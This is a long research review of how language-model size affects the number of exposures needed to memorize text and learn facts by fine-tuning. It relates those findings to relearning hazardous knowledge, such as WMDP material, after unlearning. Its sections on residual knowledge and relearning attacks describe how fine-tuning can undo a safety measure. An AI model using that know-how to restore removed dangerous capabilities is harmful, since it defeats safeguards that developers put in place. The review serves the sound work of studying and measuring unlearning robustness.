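# How model size affects the speed at which language models learn new facts from fine-tuning, and what this implies for restoring unlearned knowledge

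## What it means to learn a fact, and what is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing. Anyone who can modify a copy may later teach it new facts by training it further on a small collection of chosen texts, which is called fine-tuning. Several research groups have found that larger models memorize training text and learn new facts after fewer repetitions than smaller ones. This matters for safety because developers sometimes train a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, and later fine-tuning can restore that knowledge. If larger models learn faster, an attacker might need less material to undo the removal in a larger model, but whether that follows depends on what "faster" means.

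A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model processes inputs and generates outputs (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). Most of them are weights, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Model size means the number of trainable parameters, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. A mixture-of-experts model has both a total size and a smaller active size, because each piece of text passes through only some of its parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses the active count to estimate how much computation is needed. Any comparison across sizes has to state which count it uses.

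Pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Text is measured in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *UberWeb* reports that Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning runs are far smaller, often thousands or millions of tokens.

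Both phases repeat one loop. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the true next token shrinks: at a probability of one half it is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and at one in a hundred it is 4.6. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, taught models facts about invented authors through questions and answers, and they computed the loss over the answer alone:

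$$\ell = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} -\log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer, and |*a*| is the answer's length in tokens. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Each update is called a step and uses a batch, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the set of examples in one training iteration. A multiplier called the learning rate controls how far the weights move, so a step in one experiment can produce far more learning than a step in another.

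### Exposures, samples, steps and tokens

Studies of learning speed count four different things. An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a given text or fact. A distinct sample is one separate training text, counted once however often it recurs. Steps count updates. Tokens, or the computing work that follows from them, count the volume of text processed. If a run contains only the samples in question and each comes up equally often, then

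steps = distinct samples × exposures / batch size.

For example, training on 200 samples with 16 exposures each and a batch size of 8 takes 200 × 16 / 8 = 400 steps. Maini and colleagues trained on 4,000 question-answer pairs for five passes with a batch size of 32, which took 625 steps.

| Distinct samples | Exposures of each | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8 | 400 |
| 800 | 4 | 8 | 400 |
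| 3,200 | 1 | 8 | 400 |
| 200 | 16 | 32 | 100 |

A model reported to have learned something "in 400 steps" could therefore have had 200 texts to learn from or 3,200, which is a large difference for someone who has to find the texts.

The formula also fails when other text fills most of the batches. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of existing models and inserted passages about invented entities once every hundred steps, so ten exposures to a fact were spread over roughly a thousand steps. Their design also separates exposures to a text from exposures to a fact. In one condition the model trained on the identical passage ten times, and in another it trained on ten different paraphrases. Both gave ten exposures to the fact, but the first used one distinct sample and the second used ten.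 Identical repetition produced larger immediate gains but faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the two conditions were at about the same level.

Training compute grows with model size, so a larger model can learn in fewer exposures and still use more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation for training compute, 6 × *N* × *T* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *T* is the number of tokens processed. If each of the 200 samples above is 100 tokens long, 16 exposures come to 320,000 tokens, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations in a model of one billion parameters. A model ten times larger that needed only four exposures would still use two and a half times as much compute.

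### One fact, asked three ways

What counts as having learned a fact also varies. Suppose the training text contains the invented sentence "The engineer Marta Quill finished the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1911." A tester can give the model everything up to the date and check whether it supplies "1911". This tests verbatim memorization, the word-for-word reproduction of a training text. The tester can instead ask in what year work ended on the lighthouse at Port Ellery, which requires the same fact but not the sentence's wording. Or the tester can ask whether a captain in 1905 could have steered by the finished lighthouse, which requires comparing two dates. Usable knowledge means correct answers when a question rewords the fact or requires its application, as the last two questions do.

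Chang and colleagues built 1,800 such probes for their invented passages. Some repeated a training sentence, some paraphrased one, and some required the model to combine several. Each exposure raised the probability of the right answer most on the repeated sentences, less on the paraphrases and least on the combinations. When the training passages were themselves paraphrases, the gap between repeated and paraphrased sentences almost closed.

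Maini and colleagues guard against the same problem in another way. Fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact phrasing in the training data, so their "truth ratio" compares the probability of false answers with that of a paraphrased true answer. For an invented novelist who writes historical fiction, a false answer might give the genre as romance.

The choice of test changes the apparent effect of model size. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the invented authors and fitted the relation score = constant × (model size)^*k*, where *k* is the scaling exponent. The exponent was 0.269 for the original questions, meaning that each doubling of model size raised the fitted score by about 21 percent. For paraphrased questions it was 0.111, or about 8 percent per doubling. The scores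 measure overlap with the correct answer and cannot exceed one. The 7B model was already close to that limit on the original questions, so some of the curve's shape reflects the limit.

### Two readings of speed

"Learns faster" can mean that a model needs a smaller budget to reach a fixed score, or that it reaches a higher score on a fixed budget. The same ambiguity arises when comparing numerical optimization algorithms. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) accepts both measures and notes that a fixed budget always yields a well-defined result. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, prefer a fixed target because only then does "seven times faster" have a meaning. Nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to get from 80 percent to 90 than from 70 to 80, so we can learn little about the ratio of budgets from a ratio of scores. Their argument applies to language models with little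 change.

In the invented-author data, Llama-2-7B's score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after five passes. The score for Phi-1.5, a model of 1.3 billion parameters, rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after the same five passes. The larger model gained more, though it also differs from the smaller one in its pretraining data and design. Scores from only the start and end of fine-tuning don't show how many fewer exposures the larger model would have needed to reach 0.87.

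*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measures *T*(*N*, *τ*), the number of times a model of size *N* must see each training example before it has memorized a share *τ* of them. *T* can show that one model needs half as many exposures as another, but the comparison depends on the choice of *τ*. In the paper's experiments with masked language modelling, where the model fills in blanks, larger models memorized more slowly at first but reached high shares sooner, so a low *τ* and a high *τ* would rank the same models in opposite orders.

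When a study trains models to a fixed target, a model that never reaches it gives only a lower bound on the training it needs. With a large fixed training budget, every model may learn all the facts, which hides differences in speed. Inferring that a model needs fewer samples because it scores higher after ten steps requires an extra assumption about the shape of the learning curves, which studies have to check.

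### Unlearning, relearning and their tests

Unlearning means training an already trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The forget set contains the texts or questions that carry the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set contains those on which the model should still perform well. Most methods combine two losses, one that suppresses the forget-set answers and one that penalizes drift on the retain set. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set, without having to train a new one.

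TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues' benchmark, has 200 author biographies that GPT-4 made up, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning, and the experimenter knows exactly how many times it saw each fact. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 questions, leaving 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 to retain (*Forget What Comes Next*, 2026). A model fine-tuned only on the retain set is the baseline for never having learned the forget set. Its word-overlap score will not be zero, since even the untaught models above scored around 0.4.

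WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests real knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, covering topics close to hazardous knowledge but not the most sensitive parts of it. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668. Models learn this material in pretraining, so it doesn't have to be taught first, but nobody knows how many exposures a model had. Guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since a model may know the pieces and be unable to combine them. Choosing among four options is also easier than producing an answer unaided.

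In their results, unlearning lowered the 7B model Zephyr from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions, and the 34B model Yi from 76.3 to 30.9. If both were then fine-tuned until they scored 60 percent, Zephyr would have to regain about 85 percent of its lost points and Yi only 64 percent, so the larger model could look quicker just because it had known more before unlearning. A 60 percent target would fall even further below the original scores of some newer models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78.1 and 86.4 percent for four open models on the same subject. The alternative is to aim for parity, the point at which a fine-tuned model matches a comparison model that never had the knowledge removed.

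Relearning is fine-tuning an unlearned model so that the removed knowledge returns. It can work on little data because unlearning often leaves residual knowledge, which remains in the weights though the model no longer shows it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) separate relearning from ordinary learning by requiring that the fine-tuning texts not contain the answers to the test questions. Held-out recovery is the return of forget-set facts that were not in the fine-tuning samples. A useful control is a filtered model, which has no such knowledge to recover and can only learn it, because developers removed it from the data before pretraining.

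If the number of distinct samples needed for a fixed degree of held-out recovery follows constant × (model size)^*k*, a negative *k* means that larger models need fewer samples to relearn. With *k* = −0.5, for instance, a model ten times larger would need about a third as many. Faster memorization does not determine the sign of *k*. A large model might memorize 200 samples in four passes where a small one takes sixteen, and still need all 200 before it recovers facts outside that set.

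## Repetitions needed to memorize a text, by model size

The claim that larger models memorize text in fewer exposures goes back to *Memorization Without Overfitting*, in which Kushal Tirumala and three colleagues at Meta introduced the measure *T*(*N*, *τ*). They trained six models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and tracked how much of the training text each had memorized. Their definition works token by token. The model receives a stretch of training text, and if the token it considers most probable is the one that really came next, that position counts as memorized. The memorized share is then

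$$M = \frac{\text{positions where the top prediction is the true next token}}{\text{all positions in the training text}}$$

and *T*(*N*, *τ*) is the number of exposures it takes to bring *M* up to *τ*.

Most of the experiments used WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens, which is small enough for a model to go through many times. When models were trained to predict the next token, *T*(*N*, 0.9) fell with every increase in model size. For other thresholds between 0.4 and 0.95 it generally fell too, but unevenly. At 0.4 the curve was almost flat, because every model reached that threshold within the first few passes, and the advantage of larger models grew as the threshold rose. With masked language modelling, larger models started more slowly, but above a threshold somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7 they consistently needed fewer exposures.

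Tirumala and colleagues also trained on a corpus of 39 billion tokens. Repeated passes over it took too much compute, so they counted training steps instead of exposures. Larger models again needed fewer steps, and the slow start disappeared. Two features of the setup weaken this result. The two largest models processed about two million tokens per step and the two smallest half a million, so their step counts are not directly comparable. The score also covered only the current batch, which is mostly new text during a first pass through the data, so it partly measures general skill at predicting language.

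Larger models memorized faster even though they used lower learning rates, and they still reached 90 percent memorization sooner when the researchers fixed the rate. They also generally memorized more before they began overfitting, the stage at which a model improves on its training text and gets worse on other text, so overfitting alone does not explain the difference. Larger models also forgot less. When the researchers trained models once on a batch of new text and then went back to the usual data, memory of the batch dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models.

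A 355-million-parameter model memorized nouns, proper nouns and numbers noticeably earlier than verbs and adjectives. This is relevant to learning facts because most factual questions ask for names and dates.

### What 90 percent of tokens leaves out

A model that predicts 90 percent of a text's tokens correctly may still be unable to recite it. If its errors fell at random, it would get a 50-token passage entirely right about once in 200 tries. Tirumala and colleagues found that the average unbroken run of memorized tokens was much shorter than their texts, which averaged 430 tokens.

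A deeper problem with the measure is that many tokens can be guessed without memorizing the text. Anyone who knows English can complete "the United States of", and larger models are better at such guesses from early in training. Some of the fall in *T* could therefore reflect better command of language rather than faster memorization of a particular text.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random strings instead of language. The paper trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 100,000 strings of 100 random bits each. A model can't predict these bits with more than 50 percent accuracy unless it has memorized them. The string at rank *k* appeared with probability proportional to 1/*k*, so a few strings appeared far more often than the rest, much as a few words account for most of a language's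 use. A string counted as memorized once the model predicted 90 percent of its bits.

Larger models still memorized faster, generally crossing the threshold earlier in training for a string of any given rank. The number of exposures a string needed also fell with its rank *k*, roughly as *k*^−0.7 in 12-layer models and *k*^−0.85 in one-layer models. In the 12-layer models, a string ten times further down the ranking therefore needed about a fifth as many exposures. Rarer strings reach the threshold later, when the model has already memorized many others. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that memorizing makes a model better at memorizing, and tested this by replacing all the strings with new ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time.

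The exponent hardly changed with model size, but in larger models the decline continued further down the ranking before it stopped. The number of exposures a model needs therefore depends on how much it has already learned as well as on its size. A one-layer model with only 57 million parameters memorized some of the replacement strings after a single exposure, so one-exposure memorization doesn't require a large model, at least for strings this short. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their estimates may depend on the accuracy threshold, the string length and the training settings.

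### Book passages at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested memorization of real text by pretraining models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, 98 percent educational web text and 2 percent old books. In the book portion, they planted groups of 500 passages, each passage 8,192 tokens long, and included each group a set number of times between 1 and 128. They then gave each model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one.

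Their main score, ROUGE-L, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the model's output and the real continuation contain in the same order, divided by the length of the real continuation. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. After 8 exposures the 1B model scored 0.183 and the 8B model 0.191, so neither could reproduce much. After 64 exposures the scores were 0.522 and 0.888, and after 128 they were 0.744 and 0.965. Xu and colleagues put the threshold for substantial word-for-word recall at roughly 64 exposures for the 1B model, 32 for the 3B and 16 for the 8B.

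Under a stricter test, a continuation must contain no errors. The table gives the longest continuation, in tokens, that each model reproduced perfectly from a 50-token opening, and the number of passages out of 500 for which it did so.

| Model size | 8 exposures | 16 exposures | 32 exposures | 64 exposures | 128 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 50 (1 passage) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
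| 3B | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8B | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

If the target is a single perfect continuation of at least 5,000 tokens, the thresholds are again 64, 32 and 16 exposures. If the target is half of all passages at full length, the 8B model just about reaches it at 128 exposures and the other two remain far below it. Recall starts to become substantial at the threshold of 16 exposures, but most passages need many more.

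### Fitting a power law to three points

The three thresholds invite an extrapolation. A least-squares fit on logarithmic scales gives

$$\text{exposures} \approx 65 \times (\text{model size in billions})^{-0.67}$$

which passes within 3 percent of each point. Every doubling of model size would cut the necessary exposures by about 37 percent, and a 70B model would need about four. Xu and colleagues themselves guess two to three exposures for a 70B model. They give no calculation, and the guess implies a steeper decline beyond 8B, with an exponent between about −0.77 and −0.96.

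Both numbers are very uncertain. A curve with two adjustable constants will pass close to almost any three steadily falling points, so the close fit is weak evidence. The points are also imprecise because the number of exposures doubled at each step. The threshold for substantial recall lies somewhere between 32 and 64 exposures for the smallest model, between 16 and 32 for the next, and between 8 and 16 for the largest. Exponents of −0.33 and −1 are both consistent with these ranges. The first predicts about eight exposures at 70B, while the second predicts 0.9, which is impossible because memorizing a text takes at least one exposure.

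The fitted curve falls to one exposure at roughly 500 billion parameters and to fractions of an exposure beyond that. A model needs at least one exposure to memorize a text, so the true relation must flatten somewhere, but three data points between 16 and 64 exposures are not enough to determine where.

The three models differed in training settings as well as size. The 8B model had a lower learning rate, a shorter warm-up and stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Such settings can move the threshold. In separate runs at 1B, Xu and colleagues found that larger batches raised ROUGE-L by up to 0.15 for the most repeated passages, with the total training text held constant.

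Corpus size would probably also change the answer. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted chosen texts between 0 and 256 times at random. The same number of insertions produced stronger memorization in the smaller corpus. They also found that models can forget inserted text that stops appearing. Llama 3, which includes a 70B model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 180 times as many as were used for the models behind the three thresholds. Four exposures in a corpus of that size would be far more diluted than the extrapolation assumes.

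A passage's position also affects whether a model can recite it. When Xu and colleagues placed 4,000 tokens of changing, unrelated text before the repeated passage, neither the 1B nor the 8B model could recite the passage after 128 exposures, and both scored 0.181. The 8B model had still learned something, since its perplexity on the real continuation (roughly the number of plausible next tokens) fell from 82 for passages seen once to 3.6 for those seen 128 times. A recitation test can miss what a model has stored, so the number of exposures needed for recitation depends on how easily a prompt elicits the text.

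### Memorizing more is not memorizing faster

Much of the evidence that people cite for faster memorization in larger models measures how much text a model has memorized by the end of training, not how many repetitions each text needed. Suppose a small and a large model both need ten exposures to memorize a text, but the large one has room for twice as many texts. If every text appears twenty times in training, a test afterward will extract twice as many texts from the large model, though it learned none of them in fewer exposures.

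Extraction studies carry out this kind of test. The best known, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, counts a string as memorized if a finished model continues it correctly from a prompt of a given length. According to Tirumala and colleagues, whose own work differs on this point, that study found that memorization depends on model size, duplication in the training data and prompt length. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. It counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

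"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" sorts memorized sequences into three groups: those with at least six copies in the training data, those that follow a simple pattern, such as counting upward, and rare sequences that fit neither description. Larger models memorized more sequences in total, and the share of rare ones grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest. This comes close to showing faster memorization, because a larger share of what the big model retained had appeared only a few times. But the study examined only finished models, so it cannot separate quicker learning from better retention or greater capacity. The rare group also included many legal and religious texts, and slightly different versions of these may occur elsewhere in the data.

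*FictionalQA* (2025) reports that the literature consistently finds higher rates of memorization in larger models, and that larger models can memorize after fewer repetitions. The evidence for higher rates is much stronger than the evidence for fewer repetitions. Studies of ordinary training data compare texts that differ in many ways besides their number of copies, and a text with many copies may also be easier to learn. Wei and colleagues therefore chose at random which texts to repeat.

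Nguyen and colleagues measured memorization capacity and speed in the same models. Capacity rose in direct proportion to model size, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and larger models also memorized faster. Greater capacity does not by itself explain why larger models learn more from each exposure. Nguyen and colleagues propose an explanation, which belongs with the other explanations of the effect. Their work and the 2022 measurements support the claim that larger models memorize faster. The extraction studies are compatible with that claim, but their results would look much the same if it were false.

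### How often a fact has to appear

Reciting a text also differs from knowing a fact, and two studies vary how often facts appear in pretraining. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used a smaller and a larger version of each of four designs, two of which were transformers. They estimated how often a fact appeared by counting the sentences that mention both of its parts, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, including sentences that don't state the connection. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to the true statement than to versions with wrong answers.

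On facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences, the larger version of every design scored higher. The Llama design's score rose from 29.1 to 32.7 percent between 208 and 360 million parameters. More frequent facts showed no consistent pattern, and the Llama design's score on them fell from 88.7 to 85.4 percent.

Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* occurrences:

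$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

The constant 0.88 is the same for all models, and *α* measures how efficiently each one learns. *α* was 0.103 for the smaller Llama and 0.120 for the larger. Solving for *F* = 0.5 gives about 240 occurrences for the smaller model and 110 for the larger, so the number needed falls by more than half for a model only 1.7 times as large. That drop looks too steep to rely on, and small errors in *α* would change it a lot. Design also matters about as much as size. The 208-million-parameter Llama had a higher *α* than the larger versions of two other designs, which have 355 and 406 million parameters. The researchers leave open whether the trend continues above one billion parameters.

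Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, controlled the frequency directly. They removed passages containing their test facts from a corpus of 58 billion tokens, then inserted 28,108 facts, such as the material of an object or the capital of a country, as short sentences. Each fact appeared between 10 and 10,000 times. They trained models of seven sizes, from 137 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested them with four-choice questions. At any given frequency larger models remembered more. Accuracy did not keep rising with frequency, though. It peaked and then fell, eventually below that of a model given no inserted facts. They described the curve as

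$$P(F) = a\,F^{\,b}\,e^{-cF}$$

where *F* is the number of insertions and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted for each model. The first factor raises accuracy with repetition and the exponential lowers it, so the peak lies at *F* = *b*/*c*. That peak came at lower frequencies in larger models, and Lv and colleagues conclude that larger models need proportionally less insertion.

The peak is the frequency beyond which more repetition does harm. It could fall while the number of exposures needed to reach, say, 80 percent accuracy stayed the same, so a lower peak does not show that fewer repetitions are needed. Part of the harm may come from the volume of repeated text. At 10,000 insertions each, the facts amount to 281 million sentences, or about 5 percent of the corpus if a sentence averages ten tokens. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which general performance suffered once heavily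 repeated text passed 3 percent.

The best frequency also rose when the corpus grew to 75 and 100 billion tokens, which agrees with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found. But the formula that Lv and colleagues propose for predicting the peak from total training compute, *F* = *A*/*C*^*α* + *E*, gives a lower peak for a larger corpus if its constants are fixed, because compute *C* grows with the amount of text as well as with model size. To match this result, the constants would have to change with corpus size.

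Lv and colleagues gave models 100 exposures to each fact, either as one sentence repeated 100 times or as ten different wordings repeated ten times each. Varied wording helped the smallest models, but the benefit shrank as models got larger. The larger models learned these simple facts about as well from a single repeated sentence.

### How far this carries over to fine-tuning

All of these models learned from scratch, on running text or random strings, and the facts or passages being tested were usually a small part of their training data. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a language and a great deal about the world, and it trains on a small set of texts, often with repeated exposures close together. Both differences could reduce the number of exposures needed, though not necessarily by the same amount for every model size. A drop from 64 to 16 exposures in pretraining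 therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of model size in fine-tuning, which separate experiments have measured directly.

A side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest to fine-tuning here. They copied one-layer models at intervals during training, froze the part that passes information between positions, and trained the rest on unseen strings for at most 1,000 steps. Larger models reached higher accuracy, and their advantage grew the longer the original model had trained. But the strings were random, so learning one gave no information about another, and the models had to store each separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a larger model would need fewer distinct samples to recover related facts.

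## Fine-tuning new facts into pretrained models of different sizes

To compare how fast models of different sizes learn from fine-tuning, researchers need facts that none of the models already knows. Larger models usually know more from pretraining, and models learn facts consistent with their pretraining much faster than new ones. The usual reference for this difference in speed is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024). According to *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026), the paper by Gekhman and colleagues found both this difference and that models become more likely to make up answers as they learn the new facts.

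Suppose a test covers 100 real facts, of which a small model already knows 30 and a large one 60. A short fine-tuning run gets each model to recall every fact it already knew and teaches it a tenth of the facts it didn't. The large model then scores 64 and the small one 37, even though the large one learned four new facts and the small one seven.

Dhankhar and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes to compare ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, in which a second network generates changes to the model's weights. Their results can't show how quickly models of each size learn new facts. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may already have been trained on some of them. The questions in their standard test also share no fact with the training questions, so a fine-tuned model has to answer from older knowledge or by inference.

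Later research on why new facts are hard to learn suggests that the form of the training text matters as much as its content, and that models often store a fact but fail to retrieve it. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites three 2026 papers on this retrieval problem. Two of them, one by Gekhman and others, found that reasoning can help models recall facts. The third argues that recall limits even the most capable models more than storage does. If so, a larger model could score higher because it retrieves facts better, even if it stores them no faster.

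### Recent events in four training formats

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, wrote 126 short facts about seven events, including the 2024 Olympic Games and the men's T20 cricket World Cup, that happened after most open models' training data ended. They turned each fact into four kinds of exercise: a question with its answer, a sentence with a blank to fill in, a translation from French into English, and a conversion into JSON, a structured data format. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each kind of exercise.

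The test had one question per fact, worded differently from the training question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders 94 percent of the time. Jan and colleagues report that models retained 48 percent of the facts on average after question-answer training and 17 percent after translation. The five question-answer scores in their table average 53 percent, so the 48 percent figure may be an error, but the gap between formats is large either way.

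They then compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Question-answer | Fill in the blank | Text to JSON | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | not reported | 38 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| 3B | 8 | 45 | 40 | 23 | 14 |
| 32B | 15 | 63 | 47 | 33 | 26 |
| 72B | 15 | 72 | 56 | 39 | 34 |

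Scores rise with model size in every column. Part of the difference existed before fine-tuning, when the 3B model already answered 8 percent of the questions and the 72B model 15 percent. With these starting scores subtracted, the three larger models gained 37, 48 and 57 points on question answering, so the 72B model learned more from the same material.

Differences between neighbouring sizes are less certain. Each of the 126 questions is worth 0.8 points, and a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gap between 38 and 45 percent is about nine questions, which could be chance, and the gap between 13 and 14 percent is about one question. The paper doesn't state how many passes the models made over the data, so readers can't convert these scores into exposures per fact.

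Jan and colleagues say that retention follows a power law in model size but give no exponent. Fitting the four question-answer scores gives about 0.16, so a model ten times larger scores about 1.4 times as high. The translation scores start much lower and give a higher exponent, about 0.25, even though they rise by 21 percentage points between the smallest and largest models, compared with 34 for question-answer training. The fitted exponent therefore depends heavily on the starting score.

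Training format mattered more than model size here. The 72B model learned less from translation (34 percent) than the 1.5B model learned from questions and answers (38 percent). Jan and colleagues explain this by saying that answering questions requires comprehension, while translation is closer to mapping one string onto another. But whether the prompt already contains the fact may be enough to explain the difference. In the translation exercise, the French sentence in the prompt contains the fact, so a model can produce the right output from the prompt alone. The loss on those tokens starts low, and training changes the weights little. The same applies to JSON conversion. A question does not contain its answer, so the model has to supply the answer from its weights.

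### The same pattern in Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran a much larger study of formats. They fine-tuned two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, in almost 4,000 combinations of training and test conditions. The facts were made up, though some were about real people, companies and species. Each model had 20, 200 or 4,000 facts to learn, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. The study used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, so "model size" here refers mostly to weights that did not change.

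Question-answer pairs were again among the best training formats. Encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst, even though such text is common in pretraining data. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 passes over 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, and it then correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about them. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Models also did poorly when they had to use a learned fact as one step in a chain of reasoning, even if they could state it when asked directly.

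Zhao and colleagues report that these patterns were the same in both models, regardless of size. This finding covers only the ranking of conditions, so it doesn't show that size makes no difference to learning speed. Two models can both do better with questions than with articles while one needs half as many exposures as the other. Google has not published parameter counts for either model, so we can't calculate a scaling exponent from this comparison.

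Accuracy also fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion and the number of passes increased. Model size may therefore matter more with thousands of facts to learn than with a few dozen, but Zhao and colleagues plotted this decline only for Pro. None of the other fine-tuning studies here varied both the number of facts and model size.

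### Invented news and its consequences

The Gemini results suggest that applying a new fact is harder than repeating it. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested application directly across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They invented 75 news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, and wrote five four-choice questions about the consequences of each item. One item says that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The model has to apply the definition to get the answer, 28.

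Initial fine-tuning on the news items themselves, placed in short conversations, gave poor results at every size. The models from 3B up could answer the questions well when the news item was in the prompt. They could therefore reason about the news but had not absorbed it in a usable form, and a tenfold increase in size did not fix this.

The 0.5B and 1.5B models often failed even with the news in the prompt. Their low scores after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of slow learning, because a model that can't work out a consequence when the fact is in its prompt won't do so from memory either. This problem affects any test of usable knowledge and tends to exaggerate the effect of size. Zhao and colleagues guarded against it by keeping only questions that were answered correctly five times out of five with the relevant information in the prompt.

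Park and colleagues then tried a method in which the model reads a news item, writes questions and answers about it, and trains on those without the item. They used up to 1,024 generated conversations per item. This worked much better, and larger models reached higher accuracy. In mathematics and coding, the larger models scored nearly as well as they did with the news in the prompt, but the gap was wider in other subjects.

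The larger models had also written their own training data, which was probably better than the small models' data. To separate the two effects, Park and colleagues trained every model on every model's data, 36 combinations in all. Scores were high only when both the model and the model that wrote its data were large enough, so neither size nor good data could make up for a lack of the other. Models trained on a weaker model's data could still do better than that weaker model. Size itself therefore helps, but some of the larger models' advantage in the first comparison came from their data.

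Park and colleagues found that models of every size learned almost nothing when the training conversation began with the news item and then asked questions about it. They attribute this to the answers being easy to predict with the news item in context, which leaves little for training to correct. The same mechanism may explain the weak translation scores in the study by Jan and colleagues, although the largest model there learned a third of the facts.

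Park and colleagues' compute result bears most directly on learning speed. On the mathematics items, models of 3B parameters and above reached similar accuracy for the same fine-tuning compute. Since compute per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, a 32B model would reach that accuracy with about 9 percent as many tokens as a 3B model. The number of training tokens needed would therefore scale with model size with an exponent of about −1.

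Park and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that larger models learn from fewer samples, and they say it's unclear whether the result extends to other data. The evidence covers 15 news items in one subject, and each model trained on questions it had written itself. Every model had to learn the same 15 items, so using fewer tokens meant training on fewer generated examples about each item, not on fewer distinct items.

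### How much text it takes to match retrieval

Han and colleagues come closest to measuring the training needed to reach a target. They used QuaLITY, a reading-comprehension test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 fictional stories, which total about 1.75 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B generated questions with answers and rewritten documents from the stories. Han and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on this text in two passes. Because the same model wrote the training text for all four, the larger models did not benefit from writing better data for themselves, as they might have in the news experiment.

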